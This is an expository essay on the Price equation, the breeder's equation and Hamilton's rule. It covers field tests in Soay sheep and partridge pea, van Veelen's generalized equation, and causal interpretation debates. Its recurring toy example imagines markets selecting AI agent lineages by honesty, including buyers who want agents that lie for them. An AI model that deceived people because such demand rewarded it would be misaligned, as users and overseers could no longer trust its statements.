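Those assumptions hold well on farms and in selection experiments, where the breeder's equation is usually reasonably accurate. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest sheep makes weight the reason some sheep have lambs and others don't, so the separation condition nearly holds by design. The farmer also keeps assumption 1 close to true by giving every generation similar food and shelter. The equation's success under these conditions is therefore rather weak evidence that it will work where nobody chooses the parents.

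Laboratory populations that adapt on their own are an intermediate case. In *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023) followed the movement and body size of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* through 50 generations in a new environment. The strength of selection measured in the ancestors predicted the overall direction in which the traits evolved together, and the prediction was better when the researchers measured the traits in the new environment. Individual traits didn't always evolve in the direction selection favored.

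### Sheep that should have grown

Since 1985, researchers have been tagging and measuring wild Soay sheep on Hirta, an island in the St Kilda archipelago off Scotland. Heavier sheep survive better and have more lambs, and weight is partly heritable. The sheep have been getting lighter, though selection should be making them heavier.

Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, used these sheep to compare the breeder's equation with the secondary theorem, which needs assumption 1 but not assumption 2. They had 4,337 weight measurements from 1,829 sheep, and a family tree built from observed births and DNA tests of paternity. They measured fitness as the number of lambs each sheep had over its lifetime, using about 2,100 sheep. The family tree let them estimate how much of the link between weight and fitness was genetic.

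| Trait | Breeder's equation, change per generation | Secondary theorem, change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.57 kg (± 0.25) | −0.01 kg (± 0.41) |
| Hind leg length | +1.58 mm (± 0.53) | −1.09 mm (± 1.28) |
| Horn length, males | +12.2 mm (± 5.3) | +12.6 mm (± 9.1) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. For weight, the selection differential was large, at 7.5 kg, but heritability was only about 0.08. The breeder's equation therefore predicted a gain of 0.57 kg, while the secondary theorem predicted none.

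The standard errors are too large for this comparison to settle much on its own, since the secondary theorem's estimate for weight is also compatible with a gain of 0.57 kg. Morrissey and colleagues therefore tested the separation condition more directly. If weight itself helps sheep to reproduce, an extra kilogram should help equally whether it comes from genes or from good grazing. But genetic differences in size were less strongly associated with fitness than non-genetic ones. The evidence for this was strong for leg length (p = 0.0006) and borderline for weight (p = 0.048). They found no such discrepancy for horn length, where the two forecasts agree.

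Adding more traits to the breeder's equation, the usual remedy when one trait isn't enough, barely helped here. A version with all four measured traits (the fourth was scrotal circumference) still predicted that weight would rise by 0.55 kg per generation. Something unmeasured seems to be responsible, perhaps a feature of the environment that affects both size and fitness, or selection against another trait that shares genes with size. The secondary theorem gives a forecast but can't distinguish between these possible causes.

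The environment may have hidden some genetic increase in weight. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* describes an earlier analysis of 1985 to 2005, when adult weight fell by 100–200 g a year while estimated breeding values rose by 5–10 g a year. Milder winters had probably let more small sheep survive. Hadfield and colleagues objected that the method understated the uncertainty in the genetic trend, but later estimates from DNA markers also suggested a small increase. Even at 10 g a year, the sheep would need 57 years to gain the weight that the breeder's equation predicts for a single generation.

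Biologists have found enough cases like this to speak of a "stasis paradox". *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* (O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues, 2019) reports one in Atlantic salmon. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) separated the genetic part of selection from the rest in a wild rodent population and found that body mass evolved downwards even though heavier animals were fitter.

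Some forecasts do better. For North American red squirrels, the breeder's equation predicted that birth dates would become earlier by 0.6 days per generation, and estimated breeding values shifted by 0.8 days. *Climate change and mammals* reports this match but warns that the estimates come from the kind of method Hadfield criticized, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Other predicted changes are so small that they are hard to check. In *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird*, the equation predicts that common terns will arrive three-quarters of a day earlier after 27 years of selection, but a few warm springs could presumably shift their arrival by more than that.

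### Populations that should have boomed

Fisher's theorem avoids having to choose the right trait, because fitness combines the effects of every trait that matters. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, estimated the genetic variance in fitness for 19 wild populations of birds and mammals. They used data on 249,430 animals, over periods of 11 to 63 years, and again measured fitness as the number of offspring in a lifetime.

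Heritable differences explained only about 3% of the variation in fitness, and luck and circumstances explained most of the rest. But fitness varies so much between wild animals, many of which die young, that 3% can be a large amount. The median genetic variance in relative fitness was 0.10, about four times the median of earlier estimates. Roughly half of the populations showed clear evidence of a genetic variance above zero.

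By Fisher's theorem, a variance of 0.10 means selection raises average fitness by 10% per generation. If that continued for ten generations with nothing to offset it, average fitness would multiply by 2.6 and the population would grow very rapidly. None of the 19 populations grew this way. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that harmful mutations, immigration or worsening environments must have cancelled the gains.

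They are probably right, but they reached this conclusion by estimating selection's contribution, finding that the populations hadn't boomed, and attributing the difference to everything else. A variance of 0.05 or 0.30 would have fitted the same population records, with a smaller or larger difference to attribute. The missing growth therefore neither counts against Fisher's theorem nor confirms its forecast.

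The estimates also vary widely between populations. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns and found effectively zero genetic variance in lifetime fitness, though with high uncertainty. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness* (McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues, 2014) found very little in red squirrels.

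### Measuring the environment separately

A better test would measure the effect of the environment instead of inferring it. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (Shaw, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) did this with the partridge pea, an annual plant. The researchers collected seeds from two sites in Minnesota and one in Iowa, crossed the plants in a greenhouse, and planted the resulting families near their original sites. Fitness was the number of seeds produced per seed planted.

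The next year they planted the offspring and new seeds from the same greenhouse crosses. The new seeds were genetically equivalent to the original set, so any difference in average fitness between those two sets had to come from the change in conditions. The design gave six comparisons between one generation and the next.

In five of the six, selection produced a statistically significant gain in average fitness within the parents' generation. The estimate couldn't have been negative, because it is a variance divided by a mean. The gains were considerably smaller than Fisher's theorem predicted from the genetic variance. Changes in the environment usually had a larger effect, often in the opposite direction.

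Even the two effects together forecast the offspring's fitness poorly. At one Minnesota site, the parents averaged 2.02 seeds in 2015, and selection added 0.17. Worse conditions in 2016 took away 1.10, so the offspring should have averaged about 1.09 seeds, but they averaged 2.08. In Iowa a year later, the same sum gives 1.56 seeds, but the offspring averaged only 0.41.

Shaw and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to changes in how the families ranked from year to year. Many that did well in one year did relatively poorly in the next, and some did the reverse. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the next season would be on average would have needed to know which families it would suit, just as the market forecaster needed to know which lineages buyers would prefer.

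## Do the regression coefficients in the equation measure real effects?

The breeder's equation uses a slope, such as the number of extra lambs a sheep has for each extra kilogram it weighs. The Price equation contains the same slope when rewritten slightly. Biologists often read this slope as the effect of the trait on fitness. Van Veelen argues that it often isn't, even with unlimited data and no hidden third factor such as good grazing.

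### From a covariance to a slope

Plot each member's fitness against its trait value and draw the straight line that fits best, meaning the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points (the method of **least squares**). Its slope is

β = Cov(w, z) / Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the trait. So Cov(w, z) = β Var(z), and the Price equation becomes

w̄Δz̄ = β Var(z) + E(wΔz)

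Price called this the **regression form**. It requires nothing new except that the trait varies, since otherwise β would involve dividing by zero.

For the three lineages of AI agents, the selection term is −0.04 and the variance of honesty is 0.06, so β is about −0.67. (The slope of −1.5 used earlier came from regressing honesty on growth, whereas β comes from regressing growth on honesty.) In this market, β correctly implies that every 0.1 of honesty lowers a lineage's growth factor by about 0.067, because the growth factors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 lie exactly on a line when plotted against honesty.

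Price complained in 1973 that his equation didn't separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population. The regression form can separate them, with β as the pressure and Var(z) describing the population, but only if β doesn't depend on the population's makeup.

Suppose some buyers want agents that will lie for them, and the rest don't care about honesty. Lineage C (honesty 0.3) grows by a factor of 1.2, while B (0.6) and A (0.9) shrink by a factor of 0.9. The selection term is now −0.03 and β is −0.5. But no buyer penalizes honesty at that rate. Raising honesty from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers a lineage's growth factor by 0.3, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the growth factor. If a regulator banned lineage C and the other two kept their growth factors, β would rise from −0.5 to zero.

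Fitting a straight line to data from a nonlinear process is **misspecification**, meaning that the statistical model's form differs from that of the process that produced the data. The Price equation still balances, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### An identity for every model

A natural remedy is to fit a curve instead of a line:

ŵ = a + β₁z + β₂z²

where ŵ ("w-hat") is the fitness that the fitted curve assigns to a member with trait value z. We might expect the Price equation to stop being exact once fitted values replace the real ones. van Veelen shows that it doesn't.

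Least squares chooses a, β₁ and β₂ to make Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² as small as possible, where the sum runs over all members. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each of the three numbers is zero. For a and β₁ this gives

Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) = 0

Σzᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) = 0

By the first line, fitted and actual fitness have the same average. By the second, E(zŵ) = E(zw). A covariance with z depends only on these averages and z̄, so Cov(ŵ, z) = Cov(w, z). Putting the curve in place of ŵ then gives

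w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(z, z²) + E(wΔz)

This is also an identity, like the original, because the proof used only the constant a and the linear term β₁z. Any model that includes those two terms gives an identity, whatever else it contains. A cubic curve gives one, and a model that includes the traits of an animal's neighbours gives another. Van Veelen calls all of these equations together the **generalized Price equation**. Price's regression form is the case where the model is a straight line.

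In the market where some buyers want liars, the curve passes through all three points, with β₁ = −2.5 and β₂ ≈ 1.67. Since Cov(z, z²) is 0.072, the two selection terms are −0.15 and +0.12, which add up to −0.03, as before. The linear coefficient for honesty is therefore −0.5 in the straight-line equation and −2.5 in the quadratic one. Both equations are true of this market and would be true of any other, so the fact that the straight-line equation is always true is no reason to prefer it.

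Unlike van Veelen's Eurovision identity, these rival equations are ones that a biologist might have good reason to use.

### 27,500 simulated parents

Van Veelen proposes using ordinary statistical methods to find which model the data support, then choosing the equation that goes with that model. He illustrates this with a simulation in which the right answer is known.

The population has 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Offspring are exact copies, so the transmission term is zero. In one run, the expected number of offspring is 1 + z, a straight line. In the other it is 1 + z², a curve with no linear term. Each parent's actual number of offspring is drawn at random around its expected value. van Veelen then fits both versions of the equation to both sets of data:

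| Process that produced the data | Version of the equation | β₁ (true value) | β₂ (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + z | Linear | 0.982 (1) | none |
| Linear, 1 + z | Quadratic | 0.998 (1) | −0.016 (0) |
| Quadratic, 1 + z² | Linear | 0.984 (0) | none |
| Quadratic, 1 + z² | Quadratic | 0.040 (0) | 0.944 (1) |

The linear version gives almost the same slope for both processes, 0.982 and 0.984. This is a good estimate of a real quantity for the first process, but the true linear coefficient for the second is zero. Collecting more data wouldn't correct the error, because the best straight line through z² has a slope of exactly 1 when trait values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

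Using the linear version of the equation on quadratic data is the worse mistake, because it produces a number that doesn't correspond to anything in the process that generated the data. Using the quadratic version on linear data only adds a coefficient close to zero, which a statistical test would give reason to drop.

One reason to doubt that the coefficients measure real effects is that they can change with the makeup of the population even when the rule linking trait to fitness stays the same. For example, suppose a type with trait value z has 2z² expected offspring, so that types with trait values 0, ½ and 1 have 0, ½ and 2. The slope of fitness on trait value is 1 in a population with only the first two types and 3 in a population with only the last two.

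Biologists often describe changes in the slope from one generation to the next as dynamic insufficiency. Van Veelen thinks this description is wrong and leads people to overlook the real fault. If fitness follows 2z² and copying is exact, a modeller who knows the starting population can compute every later generation, so no information is missing. The slope changes because a straight line doesn't fit the relationship between z and fitness, and fixing this requires a different equation.

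These problems don't arise when the trait has only two values, such as having or lacking a gene, and an animal's fitness depends only on its own trait. A straight line can then always pass through the average fitness for each value. But much of the Price equation literature is about social behaviour, where an animal's fitness also depends on its neighbours' genes.

### How Hamilton's rule became impossible to violate

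Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if rb > c, where b is the benefit, c is the cost, and relatedness r measures how much more likely a helper's partner is to be a helper too.

In 1964 Hamilton took b and c to be fixed amounts that simply add up. Queller removed this assumption in *A general model for kin selection* (1992). Let p be 1 for an animal with the gene for helping and 0 for one without it, and let q be the same number for its partner. Then fit a straight-line model to fitness:

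w = a − cp + bq + ε

The leftover ε is uncorrelated with p, because least squares makes it so. Therefore

Cov(w, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) = (rb − c) Var(p)

where r is defined as Cov(p, q)/Var(p). Since a variance is never negative, selection favours the gene exactly when rb > c. The proof needs p and q to vary and not to be perfectly correlated, but it makes no assumption about how helping affects anyone.

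In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". A reply with 137 signatories accused them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory, and Gardner and two colleagues called the claim "simply incorrect". The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*, points out that the two sides were discussing different versions of the rule. If costs and benefits are fixed, the rule is a substantive claim that fails in many models, but it can't fail if they are defined as regression coefficients. He reads the rule's critics as posing a dilemma, in which the first version seldom applies and the second explains little.

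Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) argue in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* that b and c in the general rule depend on the change in the average trait value, so they can't be used to predict that change. They say the rule can only reproduce data that the user already has, and no experiment can test it.

van Veelen agrees that nobody can test the general rule, and he therefore considers the question of whether it holds ill-posed. Biologists have tried to answer it all the same. As he describes in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), they typically take a behaviour that already exists, estimate b and c by linear regression, estimate r, and check whether rb exceeds c. All 12 such studies in one review assumed that the rule could have failed. With regression costs and benefits it couldn't have, so a "violation" would have pointed to a problem with the measurements.

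One version of Hamilton's rule, rb > c, can fail. It defines the cost as what the helper would have gained by not helping, and the benefit as what the recipient would have lost without the help. Whether the rule then predicts the direction of selection depends on how fitness effects combine and on who meets whom. Van Veelen says the published studies didn't test this version properly either.

He would rather have biologists ask what form the fitness function takes, and then use the rule that goes with it. His best argument compares Hamilton's rule with an even simpler one: a gene spreads if its carriers have more offspring, on average, than animals without it. That rule also follows from the Price equation and always gets the direction of selection right, including for helping. But biologists add a term for the partner when they explain helping, because the simpler rule doesn't show that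 the gene spreads through the extra help its carriers receive from relatives.

But two helpers may achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Hamilton's rule then includes the joint effect in b and c without showing it separately, just as the simpler rule did with the partner's effect. Queller had proposed a rule for this case in 1985, with a separate benefit for joint help and a separate measure of relatedness. Anyone who prefers Hamilton's rule to the simpler one because it shows why helping spreads has the same reason to prefer Queller's longer rule here.

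### A cost that is not a cost

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines how far a regression "cost" can be from an ordinary cost by comparing it with the result of an imaginary experiment. In the experiment, we turn a randomly chosen non-helper into a helper, leave its partner unchanged, and see how the new helper's own fitness changes.

Their formulas allow the two answers to have opposite signs. Suppose that helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1, but that when both partners help, each gains an extra 3. If half the animals are helpers and relatedness is ½, three quarters of helpers have a partner who helps, but only a quarter of non-helpers do.

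A randomly chosen non-helper that starts helping therefore has a ¼ chance of gaining 2 and a ¾ chance of losing 1, for an average loss of 0.25. But the regression gives c = −0.5, which means that helping *benefits* the helper by 0.5. The result is different again for a randomly chosen helper that stops helping, which would lose 1.25 on average because its partner probably helps.

So the effect of helping on the helper varies here, and the regression coefficient is a kind of compromise between the different effects. Okasha and Martens show that the coefficient matches the result of the first experiment if effects add up or if animals pair at random. Otherwise the two almost always differ.

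Okasha and Martens also look for a way to interpret the coefficient as a real effect, using an argument that Fisher made about genes in 1941. The experimenter could choose which animals to convert instead of picking them at random. In the example, half of the chosen animals would need to have partners who help, though only a quarter of non-helpers do. The average change in their fitness would then be exactly the 0.5 that the regression gives. The justification is that this choice leaves a certain ratio between mixed and matching pairs unchanged, so the social environment stays constant. But relatedness is another reasonable measure of that environment, and keeping relatedness constant generally gives a different answer. Okasha and Martens admit that they have no independent reason to prefer Fisher's ratio.

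### What the reviewers objected to

The journal *eLife* published van Veelen's paper in 2025 and also published his exchange with three anonymous reviewers. The editors called the paper a landmark, but the reviewers raised very different kinds of objections.

One reviewer, who largely agreed with the conclusions, doubted that "generalized" was the right word. The equation with fitted values, w̄Δz̄ = Cov(ŵ, z) + E(wΔz), applies in exactly the same situations as Price's, and its covariance has the same value. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name, because he couldn't think of a better one and because the next step does generalize Price's regression form, which becomes one special case among many. The concession matters for the original dispute because it leaves the usual covariance form of the Price equation unchanged. He generalized the reading of the selection term as a slope times a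 variance.

The same reviewer questioned whether users of the equation are doing statistics at all, since they might only be describing a population or rearranging symbols to derive another result. The reviewer suggested that the coefficients start as descriptions, and that the usual standards of statistical inference apply once somebody uses them to predict, generalize or explain causes. Van Veelen didn't adopt this view, partly because he thinks the worst misuse occurs in theoretical models, which involve no data. There the modeller has chosen the fitness function and has no excuse for replacing it with a different one. On harmless uses in algebra, he replied that the papers with the fewest problems would lose nothing if they didn't mention the Price equation.

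The reviewer's suggestion still seems right for data. An author can safely report that the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.984 in a certain generation, but calling that slope the effect of the trait is open to objection.

The reviewer also objected to the phrase "true model", because mathematical models don't govern real populations. Van Veelen answered that all of classical statistics compares what different processes would have produced and never gives certainty. If the data leave us unsure which model is right, we should be equally unsure which version of the equation to use.

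Another reviewer rejected the paper outright, writing that Hamilton's rule is already general and exact, so van Veelen was adding curves to a result that needed no improvement. Van Veelen replied that he had said many times that the rule is general, in the sense that it holds for every population. His own work is general in a different sense, because it allows many statistical models instead of one. The first reviewer agreed with him on this point, and the objection appears not to address his argument.

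The biologist François Rousset, whom van Veelen quotes in his replies, gave a better defence of the linear version in 2015. He argued that the regression isn't misspecified, since its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in the model. But least squares guarantees both properties for any model with a constant term, so by that standard no such model could be misspecified, including the straight line fitted to 1 + z² in the simulation. Van Veelen also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with what the model leaves out, such as z² or the joint effect of two helpers.

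### Is it practical?

The remaining reviewer was sympathetic but doubted that many people would use the new approach. Theorists can already study complicated cases with other methods. Field biologists rarely manage to estimate even the three quantities in Hamilton's rule, let alone several more. They usually test kin selection indirectly, for instance by checking whether species with closer relatedness cooperate more.

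van Veelen accepts that such comparisons may not be much affected, because closer relatedness favours cooperation under a wide range of fitness functions. He calls stopping there "a bit unambitious". In his view the immediate practical gain is that biologists can give up testing a rule that can't fail.

An experiment from 2010 supports the reviewer's doubts. Smith and two colleagues studied cooperation in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* and extended Hamilton's rule with extra terms for curvature. According to van Veelen, they estimated more coefficients than their data could support, since the data were averages at only six frequencies of cooperators. The curvature also depended largely on how they measured fitness. Fitness followed a strong curve when expressed as the factor by which the bacteria multiplied, but was close to a straight line when expressed as the logarithm of that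 factor, a continuous growth rate.

Even on the second scale, the lines for cooperators and cheaters weren't parallel, so the gap between them depended on how common cooperators were. Hamilton's rule with a fixed cost and benefit would therefore still have been misspecified, though in a different way from the one Smith and colleagues tried to correct. If a laboratory population of bacteria is this hard to model, choosing the right equation for wild animals will often be impossible. Under van Veelen's method, biologists then shouldn't interpret any of the coefficients, which avoids unjustified claims but doesn't help them much.

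### Reasons to keep the straight line

Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, attributes the success of Hamilton's rule partly to its simplicity, which makes its logic easy to apply. A rule with a new term for every kind of interaction would lose much of that advantage.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, grants the critics that the general rule resembles a tautology, predicts nothing and doesn't identify causes. He compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes. But he thinks the rule is useful for classifying explanations. If a behaviour spreads, either it benefits those who perform it (c is negative), or it benefits their relatives enough (rb is positive), or both, or something other than selection is responsible. A biologist who knows that a behaviour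 is costly can rule out the first option and look for whatever makes helpers meet other helpers.

This is a real use that doesn't require b and c to be constant, but their signs must show whether helping benefits or harms the animals involved. In the example with joint help, the regression cost was −0.5, so Birch's scheme would classify helping as beneficial to the helper. Helping does benefit the animals that already help, most of which have helpful partners, but it wouldn't benefit a typical non-helper. Birch warns against reading b and c as direct measures of causal influence. The classification works as bookkeeping, but it could mislead a biologist who uses it to decide what to look for.

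For forecasting, Birch recommends a different version of the rule, which replaces the regression coefficients with the slopes of the fitness function at a given point. This version is an approximation that works when the competing types differ only slightly, because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If fitness follows 1 + z² and all trait values lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the slope varies only from 0.9 to 1.1, and treating it as 1 introduces little error. If trait values range from 0 to 1, the slope varies from 0 to 2, and treating it as 1 is much less accurate.

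## When can the covariance be read as the effect of selection on a trait?

A yes-or-no trait avoids misspecified slopes, because a straight line can always pass through two averages. But the selection term can still mislead us about what the trait does.

Suppose two developers, one rich and one poor, run 100 AI agents each. The rich developer can afford honesty training for most of its agents, and it also buys the advertising and computing power that make all its agents spread, honest or not. The poor developer can afford little of any of these.

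| Developer | Honest before | Dishonest before | Growth factor | Honest after | Dishonest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 80 | 20 | 1.5 | 120 | 30 |
| Poor | 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |

An honest agent scores 1 and a dishonest one scores 0. Average honesty rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Average fitness is 1.0 and copying is exact, so the selection term equals the whole rise, +0.15. Honest agents leave 1.3 copies each on average and dishonest ones leave 0.7, so the slope of fitness on honesty is 0.6.

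But honesty did nothing for any of these agents. Within each developer, honest and dishonest agents grew at the same rate, and if the poor developer had made all its agents honest, their number would still have halved. Money is a **confounder** here, a common cause of two things that don't affect each other:

honesty ← money → growth

Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. There was selection *of* honest agents, since they left more copies, but no selection *for* honesty, because honesty was not the reason they left more. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann 2025) retells Price's example of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. We call this selection on quality because we know what the shopper is looking for. If she had picked the reddest apples, and those happened to be better, the covariance between quality and being picked could have been the same.

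Confounders also occur in wild animals. Good grazing, for example, can make sheep both heavy and fertile. In the wild voles that Bonnet and colleagues studied, the covariance between mass and fitness was positive, but its genetic part was negative. The environmental part, due to factors such as plentiful food or a lack of parasites, must therefore have been large and positive.

Young voles don't inherit their parents' good feeding, but copies of AI agents do inherit honesty, so honesty did spread. Someone who read the +0.15 as an effect of honesty would still describe the change in the average correctly, but would misjudge what the poor developer could gain from honesty training.

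### Removing one cause at a time

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka discuss confounding and also raise a less familiar problem, which remains even if we define selection as only an association between trait and fitness. Fitness appears in both the Price equation's selection term, Cov(w, z), and its transmission term, E(wΔz), so changing the fitness differences usually changes the transmission term too. It is therefore unclear how the selection term can contain the whole effect of selection.

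Their method compares the actual change in the average with the change that would have occurred without one of the causes, all else being equal. (For brevity, the formulas from here on take average fitness to be 1.) Without any change between parents and descendants, the average would have moved by Cov(w, z), so transmission made a difference of E(wΔz), which is the transmission term. Without any differences in fitness, the average would have moved by E(Δz). Selection therefore made a difference of Cov(w, z′), the covariance of fitness with the *descendants'* trait value, rather than the selection term, Cov(w, z).

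The two differences don't generally add up to the total change. In the earlier market with three lineages, average honesty stays at 0.60 when retraining adds 0.10 to lineage C alone. Without retraining, the average would fall to 0.56, so retraining makes a difference of +0.040. Without the differences in growth, it would rise to 0.633, so selection makes a difference of −0.033. The two differences sum to +0.007, but the average doesn't change.

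Splitting the equation into three parts shows where the extra 0.007 comes from:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz)

0 = −0.040 + 0.007 + 0.033

Both differences include the middle part, which is positive because the retrained lineage was the one growing fastest. Okasha and Otsuka expect this part to be close to zero when mutation is the main reason offspring differ from their parents, since mutations are typically unrelated to the parent's fitness. It won't be close to zero if developers retrain their bestselling agents first, as they presumably do.

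If we imagine giving every member the same fitness and changing nothing else, we also assume that fitness doesn't affect the trait or its transmission. Okasha and Otsuka consider this assumption perfectly realistic for genes. It is less realistic for firms, because a lineage that gains customers earns money that can pay for more training. We then can't say how honest the agents would have been without the differences in growth unless we specify how revenue affects training.

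Members without descendants also cause a problem. Price set their Δz to zero, which is harmless if we only want the total change. But suppose two agents have the same honesty score, 0.5. One leaves two copies and the other none, and copying always lowers honesty by 0.1, so the average falls by 0.1. Selection can't be responsible, because the two agents were equally honest. Yet under Price's convention the plain average of Δz is −0.05, and the method attributes the remaining −0.05 to selection. Okasha and Otsuka therefore prefer to use the change that the childless member *would* have passed on. This gives the right answer here, but that change can't be observed.

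### What the arrows have to look like

A **causal model** states which variables affect which, so that we can work out the result of an intervention. The one that Okasha and Otsuka take as their default, adapted from Frank, has the parent's trait affecting both its fitness and its descendants' trait:

fitness ← parent's trait → descendants' trait

Each of these three variables also has other causes, which the model leaves unnamed. If the unnamed causes of fitness are uncorrelated with the unnamed causes of the descendants' trait, the Price equation becomes

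Δz̄ = S × h² + E(Δz)

where S is Cov(w, z) and h² is heritability, in the sense of the slope of descendants on parents. With no average change between parent and offspring, this is the breeder's equation.

Each of the three quantities can now vary independently. Equalizing fitness makes S zero. Giving every descendant the same trait value makes h² zero. Shifting all descendants' trait values by the same amount changes only E(Δz). In this model, each quantity therefore corresponds to a distinct causal process. But because S and h² are multiplied together, the change can't be divided into a share produced by each.

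Other arrows break the correspondence. Okasha and Otsuka imagine a gene that raises fertility and also makes its carriers wander into a region with high radiation, which shortens their lives and causes mutations in their gametes:

gene → fitness

gene → wandering → fitness

gene → wandering → descendants' gene

Wandering now affects S, h² and E(Δz), and it also makes the leftover causes of fitness correlate with the leftover causes of the descendants' gene. Stopping the animals from wandering would change all the terms at once.

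We can't tell from the terms alone which diagram is right. A covariance can be positive because of a confounder, and it can be zero because selection on another trait cancels out a real benefit. Okasha and Otsuka compare inferring causes from the terms alone to confusing two questions about the cash in a purse: how much is in coins and how much in notes, and how much came from each source. We can answer the first by looking, but the second requires knowing something about the owner. They advise committing to a causal model beforehand and treating the terms as estimates of quantities in that model, because the causal claim can then turn out to be false.

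### Glymour's objections

In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, the philosopher Glymour (2026) objects that Okasha and Otsuka motivate the equation by saying it applies to causal structures whose effects nobody can estimate, because of latent common causes, and then ignore this feature on grounds of "simplicity".

Okasha and Otsuka do assume "for the sake of simplicity" that the leftover causes are uncorrelated, and their result about separate interventions depends on that assumption. But "ignore" is too strong, because they then use the radiation example to show that the terms lose their separate meanings when the assumption fails. Glymour is more convincing about practice, since a biologist with data learns from the paper when not to trust the terms but gets no method for estimating anything.

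The simplifying assumption also doesn't rule out all confounding of the selection term. In the market with two developers, copying is exact, so a descendant's honesty has no causes besides its parent's honesty. The correlation that Okasha and Otsuka set to zero is therefore zero, but the selection term is still confounded because money affects both growth and the parent's honesty. Their default diagram excludes this case because it has no such common cause.

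Glymour also calls the counterfactual account ill-warranted. There are many ways to make a covariance zero. If lineages A and C had both shrunk by a factor of 0.9 while B grew by 1.2, growth and honesty would have been uncorrelated, and retraining lineage C would have raised the average by 0.030, not 0.033. Okasha and Otsuka anticipate this kind of example. They answer that selection would still be present, since it would favor middling honesty, and that equalizing fitness is the smallest change that removes selection. Whether "smallest change" is the right criterion depends on who is asking, and a regulator would care more about changes that somebody could make.

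Glymour proposes that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account. A partial derivative is the rate at which a result changes when one quantity changes and the others stay fixed. This works well for retraining. The later average rises by q_C × w_C = 0.4 for every unit added to the scores of lineage C's descendants, so adding 0.10 raises it by 0.04.

The partial derivative works less well for the trait itself. If copying is exact and we raise lineage A's honesty score from 0.90 to 0.91 while holding all growth factors fixed, the fall in average honesty over the period deepens by about 0.0007. But if lineage A loses customers because of its honesty, raising the score also lowers its growth factor, and the fall deepens by about 0.0014 instead. The partial derivative leaves out half of this effect. We need the causal model to know whether honesty affects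 growth, and so whether we can hold growth fixed.

### The same product in two orders

Frank's approach is much simpler. He starts from the product rule, as in his derivation of the Price equation, and holds that the split is purely descriptive until someone chooses a "what if" comparison and says what stays fixed. The choice varies by field. To isolate natural selection, Fisher held the effects of genes fixed and let their frequencies change. Economists who study pay gaps often care more about the other term.

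Suppose one group of workers averages 12 years of education and earns $3,000 for each year of it, while a second group averages 10 years and earns $2,000 for each. The gap in average pay is $36,000 − $20,000 = $16,000. How much of that gap comes from education?

| Part of the gap due to | Education valued at first group's rate | Education valued at second group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 2 × $3,000 = $6,000 | 2 × $2,000 = $4,000 |
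| Pay per year of education | 10 × $1,000 = $10,000 | 12 × $1,000 = $12,000 |

Both columns total $16,000, but the part that might reflect discrimination is $10,000 in one and $12,000 in the other. Frank notes that economists have worked on this choice of reference group for decades and that their lessons apply to biology.

They carry over rather directly. The usual Price equation values changes in shares at the parents' trait values, and changes in trait values at the descendants' shares. Reversing the order gives

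Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

and Cov(w, z′) is the difference that Okasha and Otsuka attribute to selection. Their puzzle about differences that don't add up is the economists' puzzle about reference groups. It also fades when changes are small. If the growth differences and the retraining were both a tenth as large, the selection term and the average change would shrink to a tenth, but the overlap would shrink to a hundredth.

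Frank remarks that several authors, including Okasha and Otsuka, have built "increasingly elaborate formal machinery" to reach an insight that follows simply from the chain rule. This is fair where the two approaches overlap, but the product rule doesn't address confounding. In the market with two developers, holding honesty scores fixed and letting the shares change gives +0.15, which is how much the change in shares altered average honesty. The product rule can't show whether honesty altered the shares. Frank wouldn't disagree, since he says that causality enters only when someone interprets the regression coefficients as effects.

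Frank also doubts that argument will settle whether to isolate one force from the system it acts in. Some people find isolating a force profoundly misleading, others find it useful, and he thinks one should understand both views. In its favour, he points out that most methods of learning and optimization, including the one that trains neural networks, work by partial changes because computing the full effect of a change is rarely possible.

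### Selection on agents or on developers?

The selection term can itself be divided between levels, and biologists have two standard ways of doing so. The multilevel Price equation adds the covariance between *group averages* of fitness and trait to the average covariance *within* groups. Hamilton believed that this gave a "formal separation of levels of selection". **Contextual analysis** instead fits each member's fitness to its own trait value z and its group's average Z:

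w = a + c₁z + c₂Z

It then credits c₁Var(z) to individual selection and c₂Var(Z) to group selection.

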